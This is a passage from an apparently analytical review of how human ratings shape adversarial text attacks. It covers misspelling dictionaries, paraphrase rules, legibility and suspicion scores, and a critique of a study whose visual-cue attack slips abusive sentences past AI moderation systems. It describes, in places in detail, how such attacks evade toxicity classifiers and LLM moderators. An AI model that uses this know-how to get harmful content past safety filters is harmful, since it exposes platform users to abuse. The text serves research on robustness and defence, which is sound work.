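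ANTHRO and TextBugger both succeeded about 80% of the time, averaged over three collections of abusive text and two target models. After Le and colleagues cleaned the texts by removing accents, replacing look-alike characters and correcting spelling, ANTHRO's success rate fell to 74% and TextBugger's to 66%. The abstract gives ANTHRO's success rates as about 83% and 91%, but these are for a hybrid that also uses TextBugger's invented misspellings. Readers still preferred the hybrid to TextBugger on meaning, but by a smaller margin (64% among crowd workers and 68% among professionals).

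The misspellings also work as training data. Le and colleagues collected a second set of misspellings from separate news comments and used it to alter a BERT classifier's training texts. On toxic comments, ANTHRO's success rate against this classifier fell from 72% to 41%, but the hybrid still succeeded 72% of the time. Training on recorded misspellings therefore protects mainly against misspellings of that kind. Against a classifier that uses only the sound of words, ANTHRO succeeded 14% of the time and the hybrid 86%.

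The dictionary is also limited to what people have written before, and they can invent a new variant by repeating a letter. The sound codes are designed for English. Le and colleagues withheld the full dictionary because it could help people evade real filters, but they offer access case by case.

### Choosing among a program's suggestions

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) turned successful paraphrases into general replacement rules, which a person then approved or rejected. They also used human judgement earlier in the process, to decide what counts as a paraphrase.

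Their program creates paraphrases by translating a sentence into other languages and back. The translation system gives each result x′ a probability P(x′|x), but these probabilities are not comparable between sentences. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share the probability and each looks unlikely. The program therefore divides by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

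S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

The score divides a paraphrase's probability by the probability that the original sentence comes back unchanged. For example, if these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02 for one sentence and 0.0001 and 0.0002 for another, both paraphrases score 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a set of candidates meant the same as the originals, and set the minimum score at the value that best separated the yes answers from the no answers.

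A replacement rule survives if at least 90% of the sentences it produces pass this threshold. Some surviving rules make only trivial edits. Adding a second question mark made one question-answering system change 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% of correct answers from a system that answers questions about images.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people or the program found better attacks on individual texts. They used 100 texts for each of two tasks and gave each text to three crowd workers, who had ten attempts with live feedback. An attack counted only if it changed the model's output and kept the text's meaning.

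| Task | People alone | Program alone | People filtering the program's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 34% | 36% | 45% |
| Film-review sentences | 25% | 26% | 33% |

People and the program did about equally well, but often on different texts. On the image questions, only the person succeeded in 16% of cases and only the program in 18%. Combining them worked better than using either alone because the program found wordings that people had not thought of, and people rejected the ones that changed the meaning.

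Approving rules takes less work than approving individual texts, since one decision can cover hundreds of sentences. In a separate comparison, the approved rules caused three to four times as many errors as rules written by experts, and took much less time to produce. Retraining the models on texts altered by the rules removed many of the errors without lowering accuracy.

The 90% threshold allows a rule to be wrong for some of the sentences it covers. A rule may also be valid for one task but not another. One rule for film reviews changes "is" to "was", which leaves the reviewer's opinion intact but could change the correct answer to a factual question. The person approving a rule sees a few examples and has to imagine how it would affect other sentences.

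*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) includes a person in the search for an attack on each text. Its interface runs an existing attack program, which the person can work with in two ways. In one mode, the program picks the words to change and lists possible replacements, and the person chooses from the list or types a different word. In the other, the person edits freely while the interface colours the words that matter most to the model and updates the colours after each change. For comparison, people can also attack without help or only rate the program's own attempts.

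One example is a positive film review that mentions Pabst Blue Ribbon beer. The program found that changing this phrase would flip the classifier's label, but its version read "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer". A person changed the phrase to "Pabst cheap beer", which also fooled the classifier and at least makes sense.

The evidence for this approach is preliminary. You and Lowd produced 532 adversarial texts and rated their grammar and plausibility themselves. With the program's help, they succeeded about as often as the program alone, with fewer queries and better ratings. Without help, they succeeded less often. But they had designed the interface and knew which method had produced each text, so other users might get different results and independent judges might give different ratings. They planned a study with about 54 participants and separate raters to test this.

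### Screening finished texts

Another option is to let the program finish and then discard the bad results. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* does this for Tibetan, a language with few attack tools or test sets. The researchers ran three attack programs against a Tibetan version of BERT on two tasks, sorting news headlines by topic and judging sentiment. Software removed any text whose edits exceeded a tenth of its length. Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and rated how acceptable it was, in appearance or meaning, from 1 to 5. A text was kept only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

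Requiring every annotator to accept a text keeps out bad texts but also discards good ones. If three annotators each independently accept 90% of good texts and 20% of bad ones, all three will accept 73% (0.9³) of the good texts and 0.8% (0.2³) of the bad ones. A majority vote would keep 97% of the good texts but also 10% of the bad ones. For a test set, losing a quarter of the good texts is acceptable because a model's sensible answer to a bad text would be counted as an error.

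The final collection has 593 texts. Of these, 377 came from an attack that swaps syllables for similar-looking ones, and 49 came from one that uses language models to suggest replacements. This is consistent with the results for English, where language models' suggestions often fit the sentence but change its meaning. The automatic filter may also have favoured the visual attack, because the filter counts changed letters.

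The researchers designed the system to renew the collection whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. They attack an older model, screen the results and use them to test the newer one. Three sizes of a newer multilingual model scored 56% to 57% on the collection, compared with 71% to 75% on the ordinary test sets. However, texts aimed at an old model reveal only the weaknesses that the new model shares with it. The case study covers only one round, so the benefit of renewal is untested. The score that Sung and colleagues developed for comparing people and models could help researchers decide when to run a new round.

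When a collection is too large for people to read in full, people can train filters and check samples instead. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) ran 25 variants of published attacks against three toxicity classifiers and obtained 936,742 texts. Three annotators judged whether selected texts were still toxic, and three judged whether a person could plausibly have written them. A fourth person settled disagreements. *TaeBench* used these labels to train one classifier for naturalness, with about 2,400 texts, and another for toxicity, with about 3,200. For a text to stay in the collection, a language model given five labelled examples also had to classify it as toxic.

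People then judged a sample of about 200 texts from each stage.

| Stage | Texts remaining | Toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After a grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After the naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After the toxicity filters | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Most of the raw texts were already valid, whereas annotators rejected many of the texts they saw for Adversarial GLUE. Keeping a text insulting is easier than preserving its exact meaning, and the annotators of the raw texts only had to decide whether each one was toxic.

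With samples of this size, the rise in toxicity from 88.5% to 94.2% is barely larger than chance would explain, and the rise in naturalness could be due to chance. The grammar check removed 50,000 texts but had no visible benefit.

If the samples are representative, the toxicity filters in the last stage also discarded about 104,000 of the 353,000 valid (toxic) texts, leaving 249,000, while removing 33,000 invalid ones. One likely reason is that every text in the collection had already fooled a toxicity classifier, and the filters probably share some of its mistakes.

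Even so, four toxicity detectors that were not used to produce the remaining texts missed between 7% and 77% of them, depending on the detector and the source of the texts.

Filtering mattered little when Zhu and colleagues used the texts for training. One small classifier originally missed 75.0% of the test texts, compared with 16.6% after training on a random sample of unfiltered texts and 14.6% after training on filtered ones. For a second classifier, the figures were 54.3%, 22.9% and 23.3%. This training also made both classifiers flag more harmless texts that an attack had altered to look toxic. The second classifier's error rate on these rose from 1.6% to 23.0%, but was 4.0% when the training data included a balanced share of such texts. Judging by the percentages, this test seems to have used only 126 texts, but the change is large.

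### Turning ratings into a score

Filters like these work on finished texts, but a score learned from human ratings can also guide the search itself, because it takes almost no compute to apply to each candidate. Morris and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a model could learn to separate real passages from altered ones, as their judges had done, and so automatically estimate how suspicious a text looks.

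Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) built a legibility score in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*. Their dataset, LEGIT, consists of single words in which a program has replaced some letters with similar-looking characters. Annotators saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and either chose the more legible one or marked the two as equally legible or both illegible. After each round, the researchers made the two versions more alike, so later comparisons fell closer to the limit of what people can read.

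They collected 30,320 annotations. For test pairs judged by three people, all three agreed in 49.1% of cases and two agreed in another 43.6%. The researchers used these answers to train an image model that receives a picture of the altered word next to the original and returns a score s. The annotators had to manage without the original, but an attacker would have it, so the researchers gave it to the model. If two versions have scores s₁ and s₂, the model's probability that readers prefer version 1 is

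P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with strengths e^(s₁) and e^(s₂). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. The usual Bradley–Terry model can rank only versions that people have compared, but the image model can score words that were not in its training data. It was also trained on the "both" and "neither" answers, which tie the scores to an absolute standard, so a score above zero means that the word is legible.

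The model reached an F1 score of 0.91 in deciding whether a word was legible. F1 combines the share of accepted words that were legible (91%) with the share of legible words that the model accepted (90%). Calling every word legible would have scored 0.68. The model also picked the more legible of two versions of a word 86% of the time. It did worse on difficult cases, with an F1 of 0.73 for words with more than 40% of their letters changed and an accuracy of 76% for pairs with similar shares of changed letters.

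When Seth and colleagues used the score to filter altered comments, a toxicity classifier lost more accuracy than it did under an older visual attack, at least when few letters changed. The ratings cover only single words, and readers can often work out a word from the rest of the sentence, so the score probably understates how much of a comment they would understand. A person who sees a word alone may also read it easily but wrongly, as when "man" is altered to "ban", so the researchers left out words of fewer than four letters.

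Suspicion has proved harder to predict. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) had people rate how suspicious texts looked and trained a model to predict the ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the ratings, accounting for about a quarter of their variation. When the researchers added the model to an attack as a constraint, people preferred the constrained version in 18 of 23 pairs. Chance would rarely produce such a result, but with so few pairs the true share could be from about 56% to 93%.

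### Turning ratings into rules

Ratings can also show which kinds of change to forbid. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used TextFooler to alter online reviews so that a classifier could no longer predict the writer's gender. In this task, the attack protects the writer's privacy. People rated 1,800 altered reviews from 1 (very close to the original) to 5 (very different), and the average was 2.82.

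The researchers then looked at three kinds of odd change made by TextFooler: altered names (in 100 reviews), wrong word forms (598) and foreign words (22). In one review, "china" became "porcelain", although the writer meant the country. Only the changes to names had a clear effect, adding about 0.3 points to the rating. All three together explained less than 1% of the variation, so most of what readers disliked was something else.

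Tonni and colleagues nevertheless wrote a constraint against each kind and repeated the attack on the 449 reviews with ratings of 4 or 5. People rated 247 of the new versions as closer to the original. Using the better-rated version of each review improved the average rating for all 1,800 reviews from 2.82 to 2.54.

This probably overstates the benefit. Most reviews had only one rating, and raters often disagreed, so some of the 449 reviews had been rated poorly by chance and would have done better the second time even if unchanged. Rating a group of unchanged reviews again would have shown how large this effect was. Keeping the better version of each review raises the average further.

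The new versions also show how a search works around a rule. In the review about China, the constrained program kept the country's name but changed "cables" to "telegrams". The rating improved from 5 to 3, although the sentence still made no sense.

A rule or score based on human judgements of one quality also covers only that quality. On one set of film reviews, people rated 69% of the altered sentences as 1 or 2 for suspicion, but only 42% as 1 or 2 for distance from the original. Many sentences therefore looked genuine but had lost some of their meaning, and a score trained on suspicion ratings would accept them.

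### What the human work costs

The price of a judgement depends on how much there is to read. Seth and colleagues paid $0.12 for 20 word comparisons, or 0.6 cents each. Tonni and colleagues paid 13 Australian cents for comparing two reviews. You and Lowd planned to pay 20 to 25 US cents for rating a text. They also planned to pay $40 for a 90-minute session in which a person would work with the program on about 15 texts, or about $2.67 per text, excluding the cost of checking the result.

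The total cost depends more on the number of judgements than on the price of each. Suppose an attack produces N finished texts and tries m candidates for each, and k people judge every text that needs a judgement. Another option is to collect T judgements once and use them to train an automatic score. The table shows the cost with invented but realistic figures: 1,000 finished texts, 500 candidates for each, three judges, 5,000 training judgements, and 10 cents per judgement. For comparison with the 500 candidates, TextFooler needed about 500 queries per successful text in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues.

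| When people judge | Number of judgements | In the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | k × m × N | 1,500,000 | $150,000 |
| Every finished text | k × N | 3,000 | $300 |
| Once, to train a score | T | 5,000 | $500 |

Asking people about every candidate is practical only if the program first narrows the choice to a few, as it does for You and Lowd. For 1,000 finished texts, having people read them all takes less human work than training a score. Training takes less work above T/k texts, here about 1,700. The larger advantage of a trained score is that the program can apply it to all 500,000 candidates and avoid bad texts during the search.

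Training classifiers on human judgements greatly reduces the number of judgements needed for a very large collection. Zhu and colleagues used roughly 18,500 to train their two classifiers, whereas having six people judge each of the 475,248 distinct texts would have taken 2.9 million. The LEGIT annotations cost only about $180 at the stated rate, excluding the platform's fees and the work of screening out 686 people who failed their first quality check.

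A rule needs even fewer human judgements, because one decision applies everywhere the rule does, but so does a mistaken approval. Recorded misspellings need no paid judgements, though someone has to collect them again as writing habits change. Scores also go out of date. LEGIT does not cover added or deleted letters, and the closeness ratings come from a single attack program, so each new language, attack or type of text may need new ratings.

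### When the search exploits a learned score

A score that is accurate on ordinary texts can fail on the texts that a search selects. Suppose a legibility filter accepts 90% of legible texts and 10% of illegible ones. From 50 of each, it accepts 45 legible texts and 5 illegible ones, so 90% of the accepted texts are legible. The attack then keeps only those that fool the target model. Illegible texts usually fool models more often, so suppose 80% of them succeed, compared with 10% of the legible ones. That leaves 4.5 legible and 4 illegible texts on average. Although the filter's error rates haven't changed, nearly half of the apparent successes are invalid, because the attack keeps most of the illegible texts and discards most of the legible ones.

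The problem grows when the search tries to get the best possible score instead of an acceptable one. The candidate with the best score among many is usually good, but the model has usually overrated it too. If true quality and score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, a text whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected true quality r × z standard deviations above average. The best of 100 random candidates will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With the correlation of 0.515 that Tonni and colleagues found for suspicion, its expected true quality is about 1.3 standard deviations above average. The score therefore overstates the improvement by a factor of about two, even if the model has no systematic weakness for the search to find.

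Searches do find such weaknesses in practice. In the suspicion study, the search could lower a text's predicted suspicion implausibly far below that of the human-written original. An altered text might occasionally read better than a clumsy original, but a large drop in predicted suspicion more likely means that the search has reached texts the model cannot score reliably. Language models used as judges have the same weakness.

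The risk is greatest when the search tries many candidates, or when the candidates differ from the texts that people rated. LEGIT's lower scores for heavily altered words are concerning because an attacker has a strong incentive to change more letters if the filter allows it.

A search for inconspicuous texts can stop once the predicted suspicion is as low as the original's, since rewarding lower scores would favour texts that exploit errors in the prediction. A second model that plays no part in the search can check the results, provided that its training data and design are different enough. Human checks should cover the texts that passed the filter and fooled the target. In the invented example, checking the accepted texts before the attack would show that 10% were illegible, while checking the successful attacks would show that 47% were. The ratings from these checks can then be added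 to the training data, so that the next version of the score is trained on texts that the last one misjudged.

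## A two-round user study that shapes an attack on content moderation

Yang and colleagues measured how well readers understood a fixed set of visual presentations, made a short list of the most readable, and let their attack program choose only from that list. Because the program didn't use a learned readability score, its search couldn't exploit one.

The attack targets the automated filter that screens posts before other users see them. It places an abusive sentence inside a harmless review and uses visual cues to make the sentence stand out. Readers notice the cues, but most filters process a post as a sequence of words and largely ignore its appearance. Yang and colleagues call this a human-perceptible attack because its message is meant to be plain to readers and missed only by the filter.

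They believe theirs is the first attack framework to use user studies in both construction and evaluation. This is probably right for attacks on moderation through visual layout, but not for text attacks in general. Morris and colleagues had already used people's answers to set the thresholds for TFAdjusted, a word-replacement attack, and then had people rate its output.

### Why readers come before the detector

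The design space has three families of visual cue. There are three ways to split the hidden sentence into pieces, six ways to place the pieces in the surrounding text, and six ways to style them, which gives 108 combinations.

Yang and colleagues separate testing with readers from testing against the detector, rather than checking every candidate text with both, because both have limits. Readers are slow and must be paid. A detector answers at once, but a platform may respond to repeated submissions by restricting the account or calling in a human reviewer, so an attacker wants to use as few queries as possible.

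Whether a person can read a sentence doesn't depend on which detector the platform uses, so the researchers could measure recognition once and apply the results to any detector, including ones they had never tested. The program doesn't use queries on presentations that most people can't read. If the detector blocks a text, the program tries another presentation until one gets through or it reaches its small query limit.

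This saves a lot of human work, but it assumes that a combination's recognition rate, measured on a few sentences, will hold for other sentences, other surrounding texts and readers in other circumstances.

### Round I: from 108 combinations to 21

In Round I, 120 people each compared 20 pairs of passages on a phone or a computer. Both passages in a pair contained the same abusive sentence with different visual cues. Half of the passages were coherent and half were jumbled.

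Yang and colleagues cite the Bradley–Terry model as the basis for this design but did not fit it. Instead, they used the selection rate, the share of a combination's showings in which readers chose it. When a reader found both versions equally easy, both got credit. A score of 0.9 therefore means that a combination usually did at least as well as its opponent, not that 90% of readers understood the message.

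The scores used for the cut come only from phone users reading coherent passages. If half of the 120 participants used phones, 60 people each saw 20 such passages, for a total of 1,200 showings, or about 11 per combination. The published scores fit this estimate. Five combinations scored 0.909, which suggests 10 selections in 11 showings.

So few showings leave a lot of room for chance. The usual way to put a 95% confidence interval around a proportion p from n observations is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. For 10 out of 11, that gives 0.74 to 1.08, which is impossible at the upper end. Yang and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 1:

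(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 10/11 and n = 11, the interval is (1.084 ± 0.244) / 1.349, or 0.62 to 0.98. It extends much further below the observed 0.909 than above it, so the symmetric error bars the paper describes cannot represent it correctly.

| Score | Likely count | 95% Wilson interval | Result of Round I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 10 of 11 | 0.62 to 0.98 | Kept |
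| 0.800 | 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 | Kept |
| 0.750 | 9 of 12 | 0.47 to 0.91 | Dropped |

The researchers kept the 21 combinations that scored at least 0.80. With 11 showings, a combination with a true selection rate of 70% would reach that score about 31% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would fall short about 22% of the time. Scores also depended on which combinations were paired by chance, since 11 showings compare a combination with at most 11 of the other 107. A Bradley–Terry model would have adjusted for the pairings but could not have removed the uncertainty caused by so few comparisons.

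Five combinations scored exactly 0.800, just enough to survive, and four of them reached the final ten. Another 14 scored between 0.70 and 0.80 and were eliminated, though some of them would probably have done well too. Excluding them matters little to an attacker, because the program needs only a few readable presentations. It matters more to anyone who wants to know which cues people read best.

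The account of the sampling also contains an error. Yang and colleagues state that each of the 2,160 passages they generated appeared at least five times, which would require at least 10,800 showings. But 120 people saw 40 passages each, which gives only 4,800 showings.

Pooling the scores gives more reliable results, because each style appears in 18 combinations and its average is based on roughly 200 showings. The averages range from 0.22 to 0.70 across the six styles, from 0.50 to 0.62 across the six placements, and from 0.49 to 0.65 across the three ways of splitting. This supports the researchers' finding that style matters most, though much of the effect comes from one style that obscures letters and that readers found hard to read.

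### Round II: what readers reported and what they typed

In Round II, the researchers measured recognition directly by asking 250 new participants to report how much harmful content they recognised in each text and to type it out. Everyone used a phone, since phones account for most social media use. The researchers ran five surveys with 50 people each, one survey for each type of surrounding review: hotels, restaurants, films, music and products. Each survey contained 21 texts, one per combination, so every combination appeared in five texts and received 250 answers.

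The researchers used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each typed answer was in meaning to the hidden sentence, and a second program to measure how many words the two had in common. The second measure can overrate short answers. If the hidden sentence were "the soup was cold" and someone typed only "soup", the score would be perfect, because every word typed also occurs in the sentence. In the manual check that followed, the researchers accepted small errors if the meaning was right. They report no measure of agreement between reviewers, such as Cohen's kappa.

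| Full recognition | Lowest combination | Average | Highest combination | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 74% | 83% | 94% | 129.34 |
| Verified | 72% | 80% | 92% | 222.41 |

Participants overstated their recognition by only three percentage points on average, but the error varied by combination. They overestimated it with some of the less conspicuous cues and underestimated it with a few others. The check was worthwhile because the aim was to rank combinations, and uneven errors could change the ranking.

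The chi-square statistic tests whether full, partial and failed recognition were equally common for all 21 combinations. Both values are far too large for chance alone. With 21 × 250 = 5,250 answers, however, even small differences produce large values. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size and runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With three possible outcomes,

V = √(χ² / 2N),

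which gives 0.11 for the self-reports and 0.15 for the verified answers. The combinations differed in how well people recognised the message, but not by much.

Each person gave 21 answers, so Cochran's Q test, which compares answers within each participant, would have suited the design better. Yang and colleagues also do not report the results of the 210 pairwise comparisons they planned. With 250 answers per combination, two combinations would need to differ by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to pass the first step of the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The highest and lowest combinations are only 20 points apart, so most pairs would probably show no reliable difference.

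Ten combinations reached the researchers' threshold of 80% verified recognition. With 250 answers, a combination exactly at the threshold has a Wilson interval of 75% to 84%, so combinations just above the threshold may be no better than those just below it.

Even that interval is too narrow for predicting results on new texts, because the 250 answers cover only five texts. Suppose the recognition rates for those five have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error of their average is then 8/√5, or 3.6 points. With so few texts, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 80% plus or minus 10 points.

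The choice of abusive sentences also makes the combinations difficult to compare. If the 21 texts in a survey contained different sentences, some combinations may have done better because their sentences were easier to recognise. If the texts repeated the same sentence, participants could have learned it.

### Did the first round predict the second?

Yang and colleagues argue that pairwise choices are a stable guide because combinations that ranked high in Round I generally stayed recognisable in Round II. All 21 reached at least 72% recognition, but the Round I scores don't support a finer ranking among them. The ten combinations that met Round II's 80% threshold had averaged 0.855 in Round I, while the eleven that missed it had averaged 0.886. The only combination with a perfect Round I score was among those that missed the threshold, and the eventual winner had ranked 15th in Round I.

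This is about what one would expect from scores based on 11 showings, since most of the differences among the top 21 were within the range of chance. Round I could still have been useful, because the gap between the best and worst styles was much larger. The researchers could have tested this by including a few rejected combinations in Round II. The screening would have been worthwhile if readers had recognised those only 40% of the time, but unnecessary if they had recognised them 80% of the time.

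Round II selected the final ten combinations and also supplied the recognition rates that the paper reports for them. The winner's 92% is the highest of 21 noisy estimates, so a new group of readers would probably give it a slightly lower score. The studies did more to construct the attack than to evaluate it. A third round, with new readers and texts made by the finished program, would have provided an independent evaluation.

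### Whose reading the rates describe

The recognition rates come from people who had read a warning and were looking for abuse. Every text in Round II contained abuse, which participants could also have worked out after a few questions.

The two surveys with only harmless texts address part of this problem. The false alarm rate was about 3% on both phones and computers, and correcting for it would lower the self-reported 83% by less than a percentage point. Typed answers also protect against guessing, since a person who only suspects abuse cannot reproduce the sentence. But the paper describes the texts in these surveys only as harmless, so it is unclear whether they carried the attack's visual cues. The surveys would be more informative if they did, because a participant might suspect any oddly formatted review.

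A rate measured with attentive readers is probably close to the upper limit for people scrolling casually through a feed. But someone targeted by an abuse campaign may read posts about themselves very carefully.

The people in the study may differ from a platform's users in other ways. In Round II, 28% lived in South Africa and 14% each in the United Kingdom and the United States, and 71% had at least a bachelor's degree. The surveys asked about participants' native language, but the paper does not report recognition by language. Some of the visual styles rely on colour, but Yang and colleagues report no test of colour vision. Fazlija (2025) describes a stricter procedure for studies of altered images, in which participants must pass a colour-blindness test and a comprehension check before they start.

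Sentence length also limits the study. Yang and colleagues state that they kept only abusive sentences of at most ten words, although their description of Round I gives a range of 10 to 30. They later tested detectors on hidden sentences of up to 20 words, using a collection of 520 sentences, 271 of which had more than ten words.

Longer sentences could be harder to recognise. If a reader recognised each hidden word with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, they would recover all of a ten-word sentence 82% of the time, but all of a 20-word sentence only 67% of the time. Real readers can fill in a missing word from context, and a long insult gives them more chances to see that something is wrong. They might therefore understand the general meaning as often as before while missing more of the exact words, but only a test with readers could show whether this is true.

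In the published abstract, Yang and colleagues report recognition above 86% alongside detection rates below 1% after three queries. The 86% is the lowest Round II rate among the three combinations the program was allowed to try, and it was not measured on the texts that got past the detectors.

The texts that evade a detector could in theory be the least readable ones, as happens when a search exploits a legibility filter, but this effect must be small here wherever the detector caught almost nothing. If a detector blocks 1% of texts and all of them are readable, recognition among the rest falls only from 86% to 85.9%. The uncertainty about new sentences and less attentive readers is much larger than this drop.

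### Why the researchers did not train a preference model

Yang and colleagues considered training a model on people's choices instead of measuring each combination, but they give several reasons against it. Nobody knows how many human judgements such a model needs to capture subtle visual effects reliably. With little data, the model's architecture, starting values and training procedure may influence the result more than the judgements do. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that already behaves sensibly, and they see no natural starting point for this task. They regard recognition as a quantity they can estimate with a few rounds of questions.

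These are good arguments against a large neural network or a system that needs repeated human feedback, but they are weaker against a small statistical model. A Bradley–Terry model could estimate a separate effect for each style, placement and way of splitting, then score each combination by adding its three effects. It would need only 12 free parameters (5 + 5 + 2), plus one for ties, whereas the researchers estimated 108 separate scores. Every comparison involving a style would help estimate that style's effect, so each of these estimates would draw on about 200 showings instead of 11.

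Such a model could make wrong predictions if the cues interact, for example if a style works well in one placement but badly in another. The researchers could have added the most likely interactions and checked the predictions in Round II. They concluded that style matters more than the other two families, which suggests that a simple model would have been a reasonable start.

The cost of data is also a weak objection, since the annotations for the legibility model by Seth and colleagues cost only about $180, excluding fees. Judging a passage takes longer than judging a word, but a model trained on passages could score each finished text. This would help with longer sentences, which the recognition rate of a combination cannot describe.

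With a fixed list of ten approved combinations and three attempts, the program has little opportunity to exploit errors in the human ratings. Yang and colleagues could have stressed this advantage of a fixed list more.

### Exposing participants to abuse

The 370 participants in the two main rounds read hate speech, violent threats, sexual harassment and references to self-harm for 10 to 25 minutes. Yang and colleagues showed them a warning and explained the study's purpose before they agreed to take part, and let them leave at any time. An institutional review board, the university committee that reviews research on people, approved the study as minimal risk. Team members who handled the abusive material took turns and could refuse any category.

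The researchers considered three ways to reduce participants' exposure to abusive text and rejected all of them. They argue that invented abuse would not represent what moderation systems face. With fewer participants, each person would have had to read more text. Asking applicants about past trauma would have invaded their privacy and excluded some of the people most affected by abuse.

Using real abusive text is easier to justify in Round II than in Round I. Round I compared visual presentations of the same sentence, and much of that could have been done with a neutral sentence about the weather. The researchers would still have had to confirm the results with real examples, because abusive words may attract attention in a way that neutral ones do not, but 120 fewer people might have needed to read them.

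The pay is harder to defend. Participants earned $8 an hour, the minimum Prolific allowed, or $3.33 for the longest expected survey. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some venues recommend higher pay for distressing material. At the expected survey times, wages for both rounds totaled at most about $1,070 before fees, so doubling them would have cost about as much again. The researchers also offered no mental health resources after the survey. They list the low pay and the lack of resources as limitations and recommend that future studies improve on both.

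Under the ethics guidelines of USENIX, which runs the conference where the paper appeared, it is unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then merely document how others could avoid it. Yang and colleagues did more than that, since they used warnings and limited the exposure. However, their content warning shows that they expected some distress, and they could have offered better pay and a list of support services at little cost before the study began. Under the guidelines, approval by a review board is also not enough, and the researchers accept this.

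### What the researchers released

Yang and colleagues released their survey materials, datasets, evaluation code and a reference implementation of the visual cues. They withheld ready-made attack pipelines for particular vendors, code that searches for working combinations on live systems, and anything specialised for material about child sexual abuse.

They admit that a skilled attacker could rebuild the method from the paper. They argue that defenders need the same information and that the individual formatting features are already available to everyone. That is true of the features, but the paper's contribution is to identify which combinations people can read, which saves an attacker work. The released datasets and cue code also help other researchers check the results. Le and colleagues were more restrictive with their dictionary of real misspellings, granting access case by case.

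### The decision not to warn vendors first

The researchers tested systems from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Enkrypt AI. They did not notify any of these vendors before submitting the paper but promised to do so after acceptance.

They defend this in two ways. First, they say the weakness comes from the difference between how people see a page and how language models process text. Because it is not specific to one product, no vendor could remove it alone, and private warnings would change little. Second, they argue that a fix requires changes inside the models, and that vendors would need the published method to make those changes because a few examples in a private report would not be enough.

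Under the USENIX guidelines, by contrast, researchers should disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it unless they have strong and convincing reasons why waiting is better for users or the public. If they neither disclose promptly nor justify the delay, their submission may be rejected. For widespread weaknesses, the guidelines suggest working through an organisation that coordinates disclosure, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

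By that standard, the defence is weak. A flaw shared by many vendors is a reason to involve a coordinator. Vendors can also inspect the internals of their own models, and the researchers could have sent them the full manuscript in confidence. The two arguments are at most evidence that early warning might have achieved little, not that the delay benefited users.

The delay also gave vendors less time to respond. The deadline for the paper's submission cycle was 5 February 2026, and the conference accepted the paper in May and opened on 12 August. Warning vendors at submission could have given them up to six months before the conference, while warning them after acceptance gave them three at most.

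A related case suggests how vendors might have reacted. Paz's *Poisoned Typeface* describes a mismatch between the text AI assistants extract from a web page and the text a browser displays. His employer, the security company LayerX, reported it privately to the affected vendors, and all except Microsoft replied that it was out of scope. According to *Рендеринг шрифтов заставляет ИИ-помощников одобрять вредоносные команды* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, Microsoft fully fixed the problem. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it, saying the flaw could not seriously harm users.

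Most of those replies support Yang and colleagues' view that private reports often achieve nothing. Microsoft's response counts against their claim that no single vendor can act, although the flaw was different and may have been easier to fix. A private report would have taken the researchers a few emails, and Microsoft was one of the six vendors whose systems they had tested.

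## How human perception and detector evasion relate

Yang and colleagues measured recognition without involving a detector. But to reach its audience, a disguised message has to get past the detector and still make sense to readers. It may do one without the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | The detector flags the text | The detector passes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Readers catch it | Abuse with ordinary misspellings | Abuse that visual cues make plain to readers |
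| Readers miss it | Invisible characters, if software checks for them | Fluent text with a subtle change |

Readers and detectors can "catch" a text in several senses. Readers may understand a hidden message, notice an alteration or recognise machine writing. A detector may flag harmful content, tampering or machine writing. Comparing readers with detectors is fair only if both are judged on identifying the same thing, and results for the same text can vary between readers and between detectors.

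### Readers understand the message but the detector passes it

In their one-attempt test, Yang and colleagues used the presentation that readers had recognised best, with a verified recognition rate of 92%, and submitted the texts to ten moderation systems for harmful content. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 16.67%, depending on the system and the type of abuse, compared with 45% to 100% for abusive sentences in plain form. When the program could try up to three presentations, detection fell below 1% across a wider set of thirteen systems.

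The lowest evasion rate in the one-attempt test was 83.33%, although the paper describes the result as "up to" 83.33%. The published percentages suggest that one system caught six of 36 texts, which would give this rate a 95% Wilson interval of 68% to 92%. Three of the ten systems caught none.

Detectors miss some abusive sentences even when no attack has altered them. With the five types of abuse pooled, the ten systems with published results for unaltered sentences missed between 3.5% and 46% of them. Three older attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and one that misspells words, got 5% to 63% of their texts past the thirteen systems, but on those ten they gained at most about ten percentage points over no attack. The comparison is rough because the two sets of results may count texts differently. Readers usually understand TextBugger's misspellings, so both readers and the detector probably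 catch the abuse in most of its abusive texts.

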